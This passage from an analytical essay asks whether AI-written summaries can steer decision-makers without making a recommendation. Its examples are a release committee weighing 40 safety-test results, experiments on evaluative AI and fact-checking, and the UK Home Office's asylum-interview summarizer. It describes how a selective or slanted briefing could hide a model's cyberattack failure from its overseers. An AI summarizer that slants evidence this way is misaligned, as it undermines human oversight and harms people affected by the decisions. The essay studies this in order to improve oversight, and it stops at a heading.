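The summarizer could avoid selection by handing over all 40 reports. But committees skim, so what the members noticed would depend on the length and order of the reports. A developer could make a serious failure easy to miss by including everything else. Elabbar calls this kind of full disclosure a "data dump" and compares it to an old mistake of museum curators, who exhaust their visitors by displaying too much.

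Drawing eight results at random doesn't favor either release or refusal, and a reader who knows about the draw can correctly calculate what the results imply. But a draw of eight from 40 leaves out any particular result 80 percent of the time. If the committee would refuse release only because of the cyberattack failure, leaving it out would steer the committee toward release. The draw also gives that failure the same chance of being included as the rude answer, which makes sense only if the two matter equally. Betz remarks that it is unclear which values a scientist adopts by rolling a die. Brown reports a reply from Douglas and Havstad that the decision to use such a procedure itself rests on values. Both points seem right, because the die favors no particular result, but someone decided that avoiding favoritism was worth the risk of missing the most dangerous one.

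Listing test results alphabetically prevents the summarizer from promoting a result after seeing it, because the order has nothing to do with safety. The person who named the tests may have more influence. "Cyberattack instructions" would come near the top of the list, while "Writing malicious code", a reasonable name for a similar test, would come near the bottom. If the page has room for only eight results, the committee could see a failure under the first name but miss it under the second. Order can also affect elections. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai, who studied California's randomized ballot orders in 2008, found that candidates in primaries gained votes when their names came first. Alphabetical order would not always prevent arguments either. Elabbar describes a dispute over a draft IPCC summary that presented Asia's emissions before those of other regions, and Asia would still come first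 in an alphabetical list of Asia, Europe and North America.

The committee could tell the summarizer how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad to hold back a safe one. The summarizer would then give the most space to findings that could change the decision given those judgments. Wendy Parker and Greg Lusk have proposed something similar for climate advice, in which scientists use the values of the person they are advising to settle choices that the evidence leaves open. Of the candidates for a neutral summary, this one answers the argument against neutrality most directly, because it accepts that relevance depends on values and takes those values from the person entitled to decide.

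A summary fitted to its user's values can still steer. A committee may not know how much it would mind each outcome until it learns what could go wrong. If it thought only about rude answers when it stated its priorities, the summarizer might leave out a finding that would have changed its mind about what was at stake. The committee's stated priorities may also depend on how the summarizer asks about them. Members may disagree, and an average of their priorities may suit none of them. Even when a single user has clear values, they may differ from the public's. Lusk, in *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View*, acknowledges this conflict and argues that whether advisers may legitimately use the user's values depends on how a democracy divides up its deliberation. The conflict also arises for a company's release committee, since many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no seat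 on it.

### Choice architecture

The claim that nobody can present information neutrally resembles a better-known claim about the design of choices. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "choice architecture" for the way someone arranges options for other people. In their example, the position of food in a school cafeteria affects what children take. Some food has to come first, so Thaler and Sunstein concluded that a neutral arrangement is impossible. They considered a random arrangement, but it could give some schools a healthier diet than others for no good reason. They also considered arranging the food to match what the children would choose on their own, but it is unclear what that would be if their choices depend on the arrangement.

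The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that influences on choice may be unavoidable, but people can avoid deliberately using one another's weaknesses. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit first because it arrived first affects what children eat, but one who does so because children grab the first thing they see is trying to control their choice. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell had made a different objection in 2005, that planners can often weaken the irrational influences on people's choices rather than just choose their direction.

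Mitchell's answer is more useful for briefings. An accidental omission can harm a committee as much as a deliberate one, so the summarizer's good intentions offer little protection. But printing the totals or stating both passes and failures can reduce the effect of the summarizer's choices. A briefing can also be compared with the decision a reader would make after absorbing the full record, which is a definite standard even if it is hard to observe. The cafeteria has no such standard, because the food must be placed somewhere and nobody can say what children would choose if it weren't.

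### Whether neutrality comes in degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether a summary can be partly neutral. Brown thinks the value-free ideal is all or nothing, so anyone who allows moral and political values even a small role in justifying a scientific conclusion has rejected it. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that scientists should minimize the influence of such values even though they can't exclude it. Betz also treats value freedom as something to approach, and the IPCC authors Gundersen interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant* took much the same view.

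Much of this disagreement is about what to call the position. Brown is probably right that a ban with exceptions is no longer a ban. But a committee that needs a briefing cares less about whether values influenced the briefing than about how much they affected the decision, and that effect clearly varies.

The earlier calculation can show how much a page steers its readers. Based on the full record, the model's chance of being safe was about 8 percent. A reader who mistook the eight passes for a random sample would put it at 80 percent, so that page steers anyone whose threshold for release lies between the two. If the thresholds in a large group of readers were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the page of eight passes would steer about 72 percent of them. A page of seven passes and one failure, which implies a 45 percent chance, would steer more than a third. A page with the totals would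 steer none of them, at least in this simple calculation. Someone with values chose what to put on each of these pages, but some of the pages are more slanted than others.

These percentages depend on who the readers are. If all of them required at least 90 percent, even the page of eight passes would steer nobody. In real tests, some failures matter more than others, so the ranking of two pages can also change for different groups of readers. A page mostly about cyberattacks might serve a committee worried about national security well but mislead one worried about medical advice. Anyone who calls one briefing more neutral than another therefore has to specify the readers and the decision.

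## What changes when the recommendation is removed

A page listing eight passed tests would probably have more influence if it ended with "we recommend release". The committee would then have two reasons to approve the model, the test results and the recommendation, and removing the recommendation should leave only the results.

Whether removing the recommendation changes a decision depends on how the reader uses advice. A perfectly rational reader who had the same evidence as the summarizer and knew how the summarizer reaches conclusions would make the same decision without it, because she would learn nothing new from the recommendation. Real readers may instead anchor on the recommended option. If they do, withholding the recommendation protects them from that anchoring, even though the rest of the page stays the same.

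### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argued for withholding recommendations by describing two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence never gives you an answer, but asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

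Most AI decision tools work like Bluster. Developers added explanations so users could spot bad recommendations, but Miller cites experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. One cause may be fixation, in which a person who starts with one answer looks for evidence about it and neglects the others. The usual explanations don't correct this, because they give reasons for the recommended option and against the rest.

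Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. Miller intended it for important, infrequent decisions in which an accountable person has time to explore the options, and a release decision fits that description. The survey supports it only weakly, though. In one of the experiments Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

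Prudence also has more power than the story suggests, because she decides which evidence to mention.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of approaches to building evaluative AI tools so far. They propose that the tool also rank the options by the strength of the evidence. In their medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. They don't regard the ranking as a final decision, but it shows a doctor which treatments the system rates highest, which is much of what evaluative AI was supposed to leave out.

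### House prices without the prediction

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested evaluative AI on 302 people recruited online. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The researchers chose 12 houses so that a statistical model's predictions were right for six and wrong for six.

The tool expressed its evidence as "weight of evidence":

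weight = log (chance of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the feature if it is false)

A result's weight is the logarithm of the factor by which Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. Evidence for the hypothesis has a positive weight, and evidence against it has a negative one. In the 40-test example, each pass has a weight of about +0.17 for the hypothesis that the model is safe, and each failure has a weight of −1.39.

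One group saw the price the model predicted and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group, the evaluative AI group, saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, no prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
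| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone states and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The evaluative AI group scored significantly better than the other two, but the difference was small.

Removing only the prediction did not improve people's judgment. Agreement with the model fell by about 20 percentage points when the model was wrong and by 23 points when it was right. Many participants ignored the evidence, which is partly understandable because nobody told them which price it was about. Adding the evidence on the other two prices restored most of the lost agreement with correct predictions and left agreement with wrong ones about the same. The better result therefore seems to require both removing the prediction and adding this evidence.

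The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show how often people would have made the same mistakes on their own. Some participants in the second and third groups must have matched the hidden prediction by chance.

Participants in the third group could also work out the hidden prediction by adding up the weights of evidence for each price. The researchers had built the model using equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, so its prediction was the price with the greatest total. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high one. With no recommendation to follow, the participants all chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

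### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, examined how well people could check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in answer to users. Trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate.

The team built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

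On its own, the AI fact-checker was correct on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while unaided people deciding by majority vote were correct on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the people did better, at 71.3 percent against 60.5 percent. When the team let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the other 1,638, combined accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

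The next experiment tested whether the fact-checker could still help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Of ten groups of about 72 people, one worked unaided and the other nine each saw a different display. The displays combined search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and one set out opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate". Only one display significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, and it showed the search results and quotations without the reasoning, verdict or confidence score.

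| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 percent is an estimate, worked out from the other two figures in its row and the share of sentences the AI got right.)

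People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence gained about 15 points over the unaided group when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. This is the clearest support for withholding a conclusion, although the overall difference between the two displays, 73.3 against 69.8 percent, was not statistically significant.

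When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse if they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence score, but not if they saw the verdict alone. A bare "we recommend release" might therefore mislead a committee less than a recommendation with a persuasive case attached. The team offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent right, but those who saw the full case still did much worse when the AI was wrong.

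The team then collected more ratings from 264 people who saw only the evidence. Their majority votes were correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. The combined figure does not measure evidence-only briefings alone, because the system accepted the AI's verdict on 85 percent of the sentences. The researchers also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may slightly inflate the result.

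Practice probably also explains part of the gain, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the evidence no longer made a real difference. The combined system reached 90.3 percent with unaided people and 90.5 percent with people who saw the evidence. People who saw the full display, with verdict and confidence, now did worse than those with no help, getting 70.0 percent of the hard sentences right compared with 74.1 percent. An experienced committee might therefore gain little from an AI system's evidence and still have reason to avoid its verdict.

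### Flags and commands

A single line from an AI system can influence people more or less depending on whether it tells them what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or the police, and were to choose the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the written summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

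Some participants had no AI help. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of the participants with AI help saw the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

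Unaided participants showed no significant bias. When clinicians saw biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim as for other men. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If a clinician would call the police on 30 percent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means the clinician would call the police on about 40 percent of African-American men in the same situations. When the same biased system gave flags instead of recommendations, there was no significant difference among clinicians or non-experts.

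That alone doesn't prove that the flags were harmless, because the margins of error for flags and recommendations overlap in every comparison except the one for non-experts judging Muslim men. There is firmer evidence in how often people did what the system suggested. A recommendation from the biased system to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82 (95 percent confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33), which is no detectable effect.

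The flag and the recommendation appeared in exactly the same cases, so they would give the rational judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example the same information and have the same effect. These participants reacted to them very differently, so a recommendation evidently can influence people beyond the information it carries.

Aviation researchers had compared similar designs two decades earlier. A status display describes a problem with the aircraft, while a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with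 no display, especially if they had the command display.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. Their study had only nine pilots per group, but the result fits the later studies. It also gives reason for caution about evidence-only briefings, since a wrong description of the ice hurt pilots' performance even when nobody told them how to respond.

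### How much proof people require

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group had no help. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, presented alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without a recommendation.

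Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell true cases from false ones from their willingness to say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that someone accepts and F the share of false themes. Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. Then:

ability to discriminate = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

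Accuracy and the ability to discriminate did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. The thresholds of people who explored without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group's. Participants with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different.

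Suppose a release committee approves 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If its threshold fell by 0.34 and it could still tell safe models from unsafe ones equally well, it would approve 88 percent of safe models and 31 percent of unsafe ones. It would therefore release over 50 percent more unsafe models. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe models, its accuracy would fall only from 80 to 79 percent, so a company that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

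A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. The unaided participants were reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a committee that is too reluctant to approve safe models might benefit from a push toward approval. But the committee should set its own standard of proof, and these results suggest that a recommendation can alter it. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

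### Whether the evidence was honest

None of these experiments tested a deliberately slanted page. Adam and colleagues' participants always read the whole call summary, so they had everything they needed to correct a biased flag. Le and colleagues showed the same six features for every house, so although the weights could mislead, nobody had left out an inconvenient feature.

The evidence that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker selected was somewhat slanted. The same run produced the quotations and the verdict, and the researchers' format required the reasoning to cite every quotation selected. When the fact-checker reached a wrong verdict, people therefore saw quotations that had contributed to it. Encouragingly, they still did no worse than unaided people.

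However, these people had several ways to find out what the quotations left out. The researchers had trained the fact-checker to look for contradicting evidence as well as support. Each quotation was word for word and appeared with the name of its web page, and the other search results were on the same screen. Participants could also search the web themselves. A release committee can't look up a company's unpublished test results, and readers who can't look further often neglect what is missing. Wrong information did harm the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, who had to fly the aircraft while judging whether the display was right.

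People read evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight claims with an AI system's help. The system gave a verdict, a certainty score and, for two of the three groups, a written explanation. Participants could open two source documents for each claim without leaving the page. About 64 percent opened both every time, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside websites, people clicked only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for 68 percent of their decisions and the AI's verdict for 41 percent. They accepted the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong.

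Everyone in this study saw the AI's verdict, so the study cannot show what happens without one. It does suggest that a persuasive summary can stop people from checking the documents. In the group with no written explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one.

Some participants also treated documents with statistics as more credible, even though Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources and participants could not tell where the figures came from. A summarizer could steer such readers by choosing the findings with the most precise numbers.

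Research on search engines offers more direct evidence that slanted information can steer people who receive no recommendation. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 study in which biased search results shifted the opinions and voting preferences of undecided voters, although the results did not include a recommendation on how to vote. The shift was up to 80 percent in the most susceptible demographic groups.

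### The good advice readers lose

Withholding a recommendation also deprives readers of advice that would have been right. In Le and colleagues' experiment, people rejected 24 percent of the model's correct answers when they saw evidence on all three prices, compared with 18 percent when they saw its prediction. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, replacing recommendations with flags reduced the influence of the unbiased system as well as the biased one. The unbiased system's recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by 1.57. The flag had no significant effect on non-experts.

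In the fact-checking results, leaving out the AI's reasoning and verdict lowered people's accuracy from 86 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right, but raised it from about 45 to 64 percent when the AI was wrong. If those figures held for any set of sentences, people would do better without the reasoning and verdict only when the AI was right less than about 74 percent of the time. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of the 280 hard sentences and 87.7 percent of the whole set. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident.

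The break-even point also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that releasing an unsafe model is three times as bad as refusing a safe one. If a committee reacted to advice as the fact-checkers did, an AI system's recommendations to release would help it only if they were right at least 89 percent of the time. This is a rough illustration, because the fact-checkers judged sentences about subjects like lakes and strawberries, not safety evaluations. But it shows why the case for withholding recommendations is stronger when wrong approvals are more harmful, and weaker as AI systems become more accurate. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

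Leaving out a recommendation may be a greater disadvantage in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 clinicians decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases the clinicians had no AI help. In others they saw a display that gathered the patient's information, either alone or with risk estimates and recommendations. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct.

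The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendations as with no AI help (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the study doesn't prove that removing the recommendations made decisions worse.

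It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. They appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of decisions the clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Their decisions were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. The risk estimates may also have helped, and an evidence-only briefing could include them.

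### The missing experiment

The studies so far don't show how much of a slanted page's influence would remain if its recommendation were removed. Measuring this would require an experiment that varies both the slant of the evidence and whether the page makes a recommendation. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The first experiment by Epstein and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of removing a recommendation. They gave 421 American voters up to 15 minutes to research the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, on an imitation of Google. The search results favored one candidate, with the most flattering pages near the top. Above the results, half the groups also saw a box that named that person as "the better candidate".

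In this experiment and a second one, such boxes shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6 percent. People who saw a box sometimes also spent less time searching and clicked on fewer results. A recommendation might therefore make slanted evidence more effective by discouraging people from looking further.

But the first experiment had no balanced page for comparison, because every group saw slanted results. The box also contained more than a recommendation. The one for Abbott, for example, added one-sided evidence by quoting a description of Gillard's education policy as "a failure".

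A better experiment could use the release decision. Researchers would write a full record that supports refusing the model, then prepare a balanced page and a page slanted toward release. Each page would come in two versions, one ending with "we recommend release" and one without it. A fifth group would study the full record, with enough time to absorb it, to show what people decide without a summary. Suppose 20 percent of that group approved the model, and the other four groups approved it at these rates (the numbers are invented):

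| | No recommendation | "We recommend release" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced page | 20% | 35% |
| Slanted page | 55% | 65% |

On these numbers, the slanted page with a recommendation raises approval by 45 points over the full record. Removing the recommendation takes away only 10 of those points, so most of the influence comes from the evidence on the page. If the slanted page without a recommendation had produced 25 percent approval, removing the recommendation would have eliminated nearly all of the page's influence. A figure above 65 percent would mean the slanted page had more influence without the recommendation, perhaps because readers trusted it more.

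The researchers should repeat the experiment with records that support release, because otherwise they cannot measure how much good advice readers lose. They should also let some readers open the remaining test results, to see whether the protection that Jain and colleagues found depends on readers being able to look further. Each page should state the same number of findings in the same style, so that only the slant and the recommendation vary.

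Such an experiment would need about 375 readers in each group, if each made one decision, to reliably detect a difference between 55 and 65 percent. Testing whether a recommendation has more effect on a slanted page than on a balanced one would take nearly twice as many for a difference of the same size. There are far too few real release committees for this, so researchers would have to recruit engineers or safety testers as stand-ins and ask each to judge several invented models.

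## Whether leaving out the recommendation hides the influence

If a page listing eight passes steers the release committee, someone might still find out. A committee member might notice that the page lists no failures, an outside auditor might compare it with all 40 results, or someone harmed by the released model might ask what the committee had read before approving it. A recommendation gives these people a definite claim to challenge. Without one, they have to work out what a list of true statements left out.

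This problem has already come up in Britain's asylum system, where caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide who qualifies as a refugee. They rely partly on interviews with applicants, and a transcript can run to 50 pages or more. An AI system now summarizes these transcripts and leaves the decision to the caseworker.

### The asylum summaries

The Home Office piloted the tool in two of its decision-making units in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it, and withdrew 9 percent because they were inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing a transcript than a comparison group, a reduction of 32 percent, although the caseworkers reported the times themselves.

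The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. Outcomes for applicants of the most common nationality also did not differ significantly between the groups.

These checks could easily have missed steering. The pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If about half of applicants normally succeed, even a comparison of all 429 cases would reliably detect only a change of 16 percentage points or more. The pilot also can't show how the withdrawn summaries would have affected decisions, because nobody used them to decide a case.

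The tool went into general use in late April 2026. By July, Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries. Citing freedom of information disclosures, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 that did neither. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed again.

In the first review, 22 percent of the sample failed, and in the second, 15 percent did, compared with 9 percent in the pilot. The Home Office may have used a different standard in the pilot, so this doesn't prove that the tool got worse. But in the pilot, specialists caught bad summaries before caseworkers saw them. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3 percent of some 70,000 cases. The Home Office has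 not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but most probably reached caseworkers unchecked.

### What caseworkers can notice

The Home Office's position is that caseworkers don't depend on the summary. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A spokesperson later told WIRED that the department's AI tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If caseworkers do read everything, an omission from the summary is much less dangerous, because they can find the missing fact in the transcript.

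Three barristers answered this argument in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that campaigns against the tools. They accept that there is no legal problem if a caseworker properly considers the whole transcript. But they find it hard to see how the tool could save time if every caseworker did that, and they suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent.

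The time saving doesn't show whether caseworkers skip parts of the transcript. People who know the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, and a caseworker returning to a case after several weeks may need only a reminder. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, but they could have spent that time reading the passages the summary mentioned and skimming the rest. The barristers suggest keeping an audit trail of each step in the decision, which might show how caseworkers use the transcript.

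The tool's design also makes the summaries hard to check. To keep the tool simple, its designers did not have the pilot summaries show where in the transcript each fact came from, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Adding references would help her check what the summary includes, but she would still have to read the transcript to find what it leaves out. Comparing the summary with the transcript is a stronger safeguard than just reading both, but nobody requires caseworkers to do it, as Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*.

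None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They believed it couldn't have, because it didn't replace any stage of the process. But a summary can still influence a decision, for example by suggesting which parts of an interview matter most. Readers also tend to underestimate the effect of AI summaries, so these answers are weak evidence that the summary had no influence.

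Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 1,000 summaries in that time, a 22 percent failure rate would mean 220 bad ones. Illingworth rightly warns that people underuse all voluntary reporting systems, so the caseworkers may have noticed many more problems than they reported. Either way, the Home Office can learn very little from the inbox about how often its summaries fail.

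### What auditors look for

An auditor with the transcript can find omissions that a busy caseworker would miss, but only by looking for them. The Home Office's specialists score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A summary fails only if the specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case or give it 2 or less for consistency.

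Suppose an applicant says in her interview that the police detained her a second time, after she had joined an opposition party. A summary that accurately describes her background and first arrest but omits the second could score well for consistency, help a caseworker get oriented, and so pass, even though the second arrest might decide her claim. A specialist could also fail the summary as not useful because of the omission. But the 22 percent failure rate may leave out many summaries with important omissions.

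People outside the Home Office can check even less. Citing cybersecurity and possible abuse, the department has refused to publish the tool's prompt, which is the closest thing the tool has to a written selection rule. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* adds that the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. The official borders inspector may examine the tool anyway. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

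The lack of a recommendation can't fully explain this secrecy, since other public bodies have disclosed their summarizing tools. Illingworth notes that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all listed theirs on the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has not, but says it is completing the records retrospectively.

### What applicants can correct

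The applicant is best placed to spot an omission because she knows what she told the interviewer. She can correct the interview record but never sees the summary. In August 2026, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that applicants "are not specifically told" that caseworkers have used AI on their claims.

In a freedom of information response that the barristers quote, the Home Office said it would not inform applicants about the tool because it was an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript. The department would find it much harder to give that reason if the tool ended each summary with "refuse asylum". In this case, the tool's supporting role helps hide its influence, because the Home Office uses that role to justify not telling the people affected.

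The barristers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tool and show them its output. They also argue that an inaccurate summary would breach data protection law, which gives people a right to correct personal data. That right includes completing incomplete data, so it could also cover omissions. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments, and the barristers wrote their opinion for an organization that wants the government to stop using the tools.

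Showing the summary to applicants would also have drawbacks. Many would need a translation, and some a lawyer's help. Dealing with their corrections could easily take longer than the 23 minutes saved. But applicants could provide information that neither the caseworker nor an auditor has, such as what they meant by an ambiguous answer. People who might be harmed by an unsafe AI model can't check the release committee's briefing in the same way, because they don't know what the tests found.

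### How the law treats summaries

The law often regulates software according to how close it comes to making a decision. A summary can therefore be subject to lighter rules than a recommendation, even if it influences the decision just as much.

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including helping authorities examine asylum applications. The Act doesn't govern the Home Office's use of its tool in the UK, but it shows how such a law can deal with summaries. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as managing risks and allowing human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and a supplier could argue that summarizing an interview is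 such a task.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets these rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wants regulators to read the exemptions narrowly because the Act protects fundamental rights. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, adds that the exemption doesn't cover a component if it belongs to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

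On that reading, a summary that caseworkers rely on heavily should not qualify. But the supplier makes the initial judgment, and it may not know how caseworkers use its summaries. Regulators should at least be able to find the systems for which suppliers claim the exemption. According to the law firm Cooley, EU lawmakers in 2026 rejected a proposal to drop the requirement that suppliers register these systems. The main duties for high-risk uses of this kind will apply from December 2027.

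The EU's highest court took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA had given a woman a score predicting how likely she was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused her credit. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

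The court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If the lender alone were treated as having made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An asylum applicant faces a similar gap if her caseworker doesn't know what the AI system left out. But a score points toward a decision much more directly than a summary does. The court has not settled whether its reasoning covers summaries, and its ruling doesn't bind British courts.

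US law puts more weight on whether the reader can check the software's reasoning. Software that supports a doctor's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration generally denied this exemption to software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed that position for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

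This approach is promising for briefings because it allows recommendations if readers can check them. By the same standard, a summary with no references to its source would be worse than a recommendation with its evidence attached. But references don't show what a summary leaves out, so a similar rule for summaries would also need to require that readers have access to the full record.

Judges face the same problem when they use AI to summarize a case. The Canadian Judicial Council, which issues guidance for the country's senior judges, warned in 2024 that no judge may delegate decisions to a computer program. That rule leaves open how much a judge may rely on a program's summary. The council released updated guidelines in October 2026, and *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) examines one feature of them.

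If the law imposes duties on recommendations but not on summaries, developers have a reason to delete the recommendation and keep the rest of the page. The selection of findings could still steer readers. A law that bases duties on how much a decision depends on the software's output avoids this problem, but someone then has to measure that dependence.

### Recommendations as checkable claims

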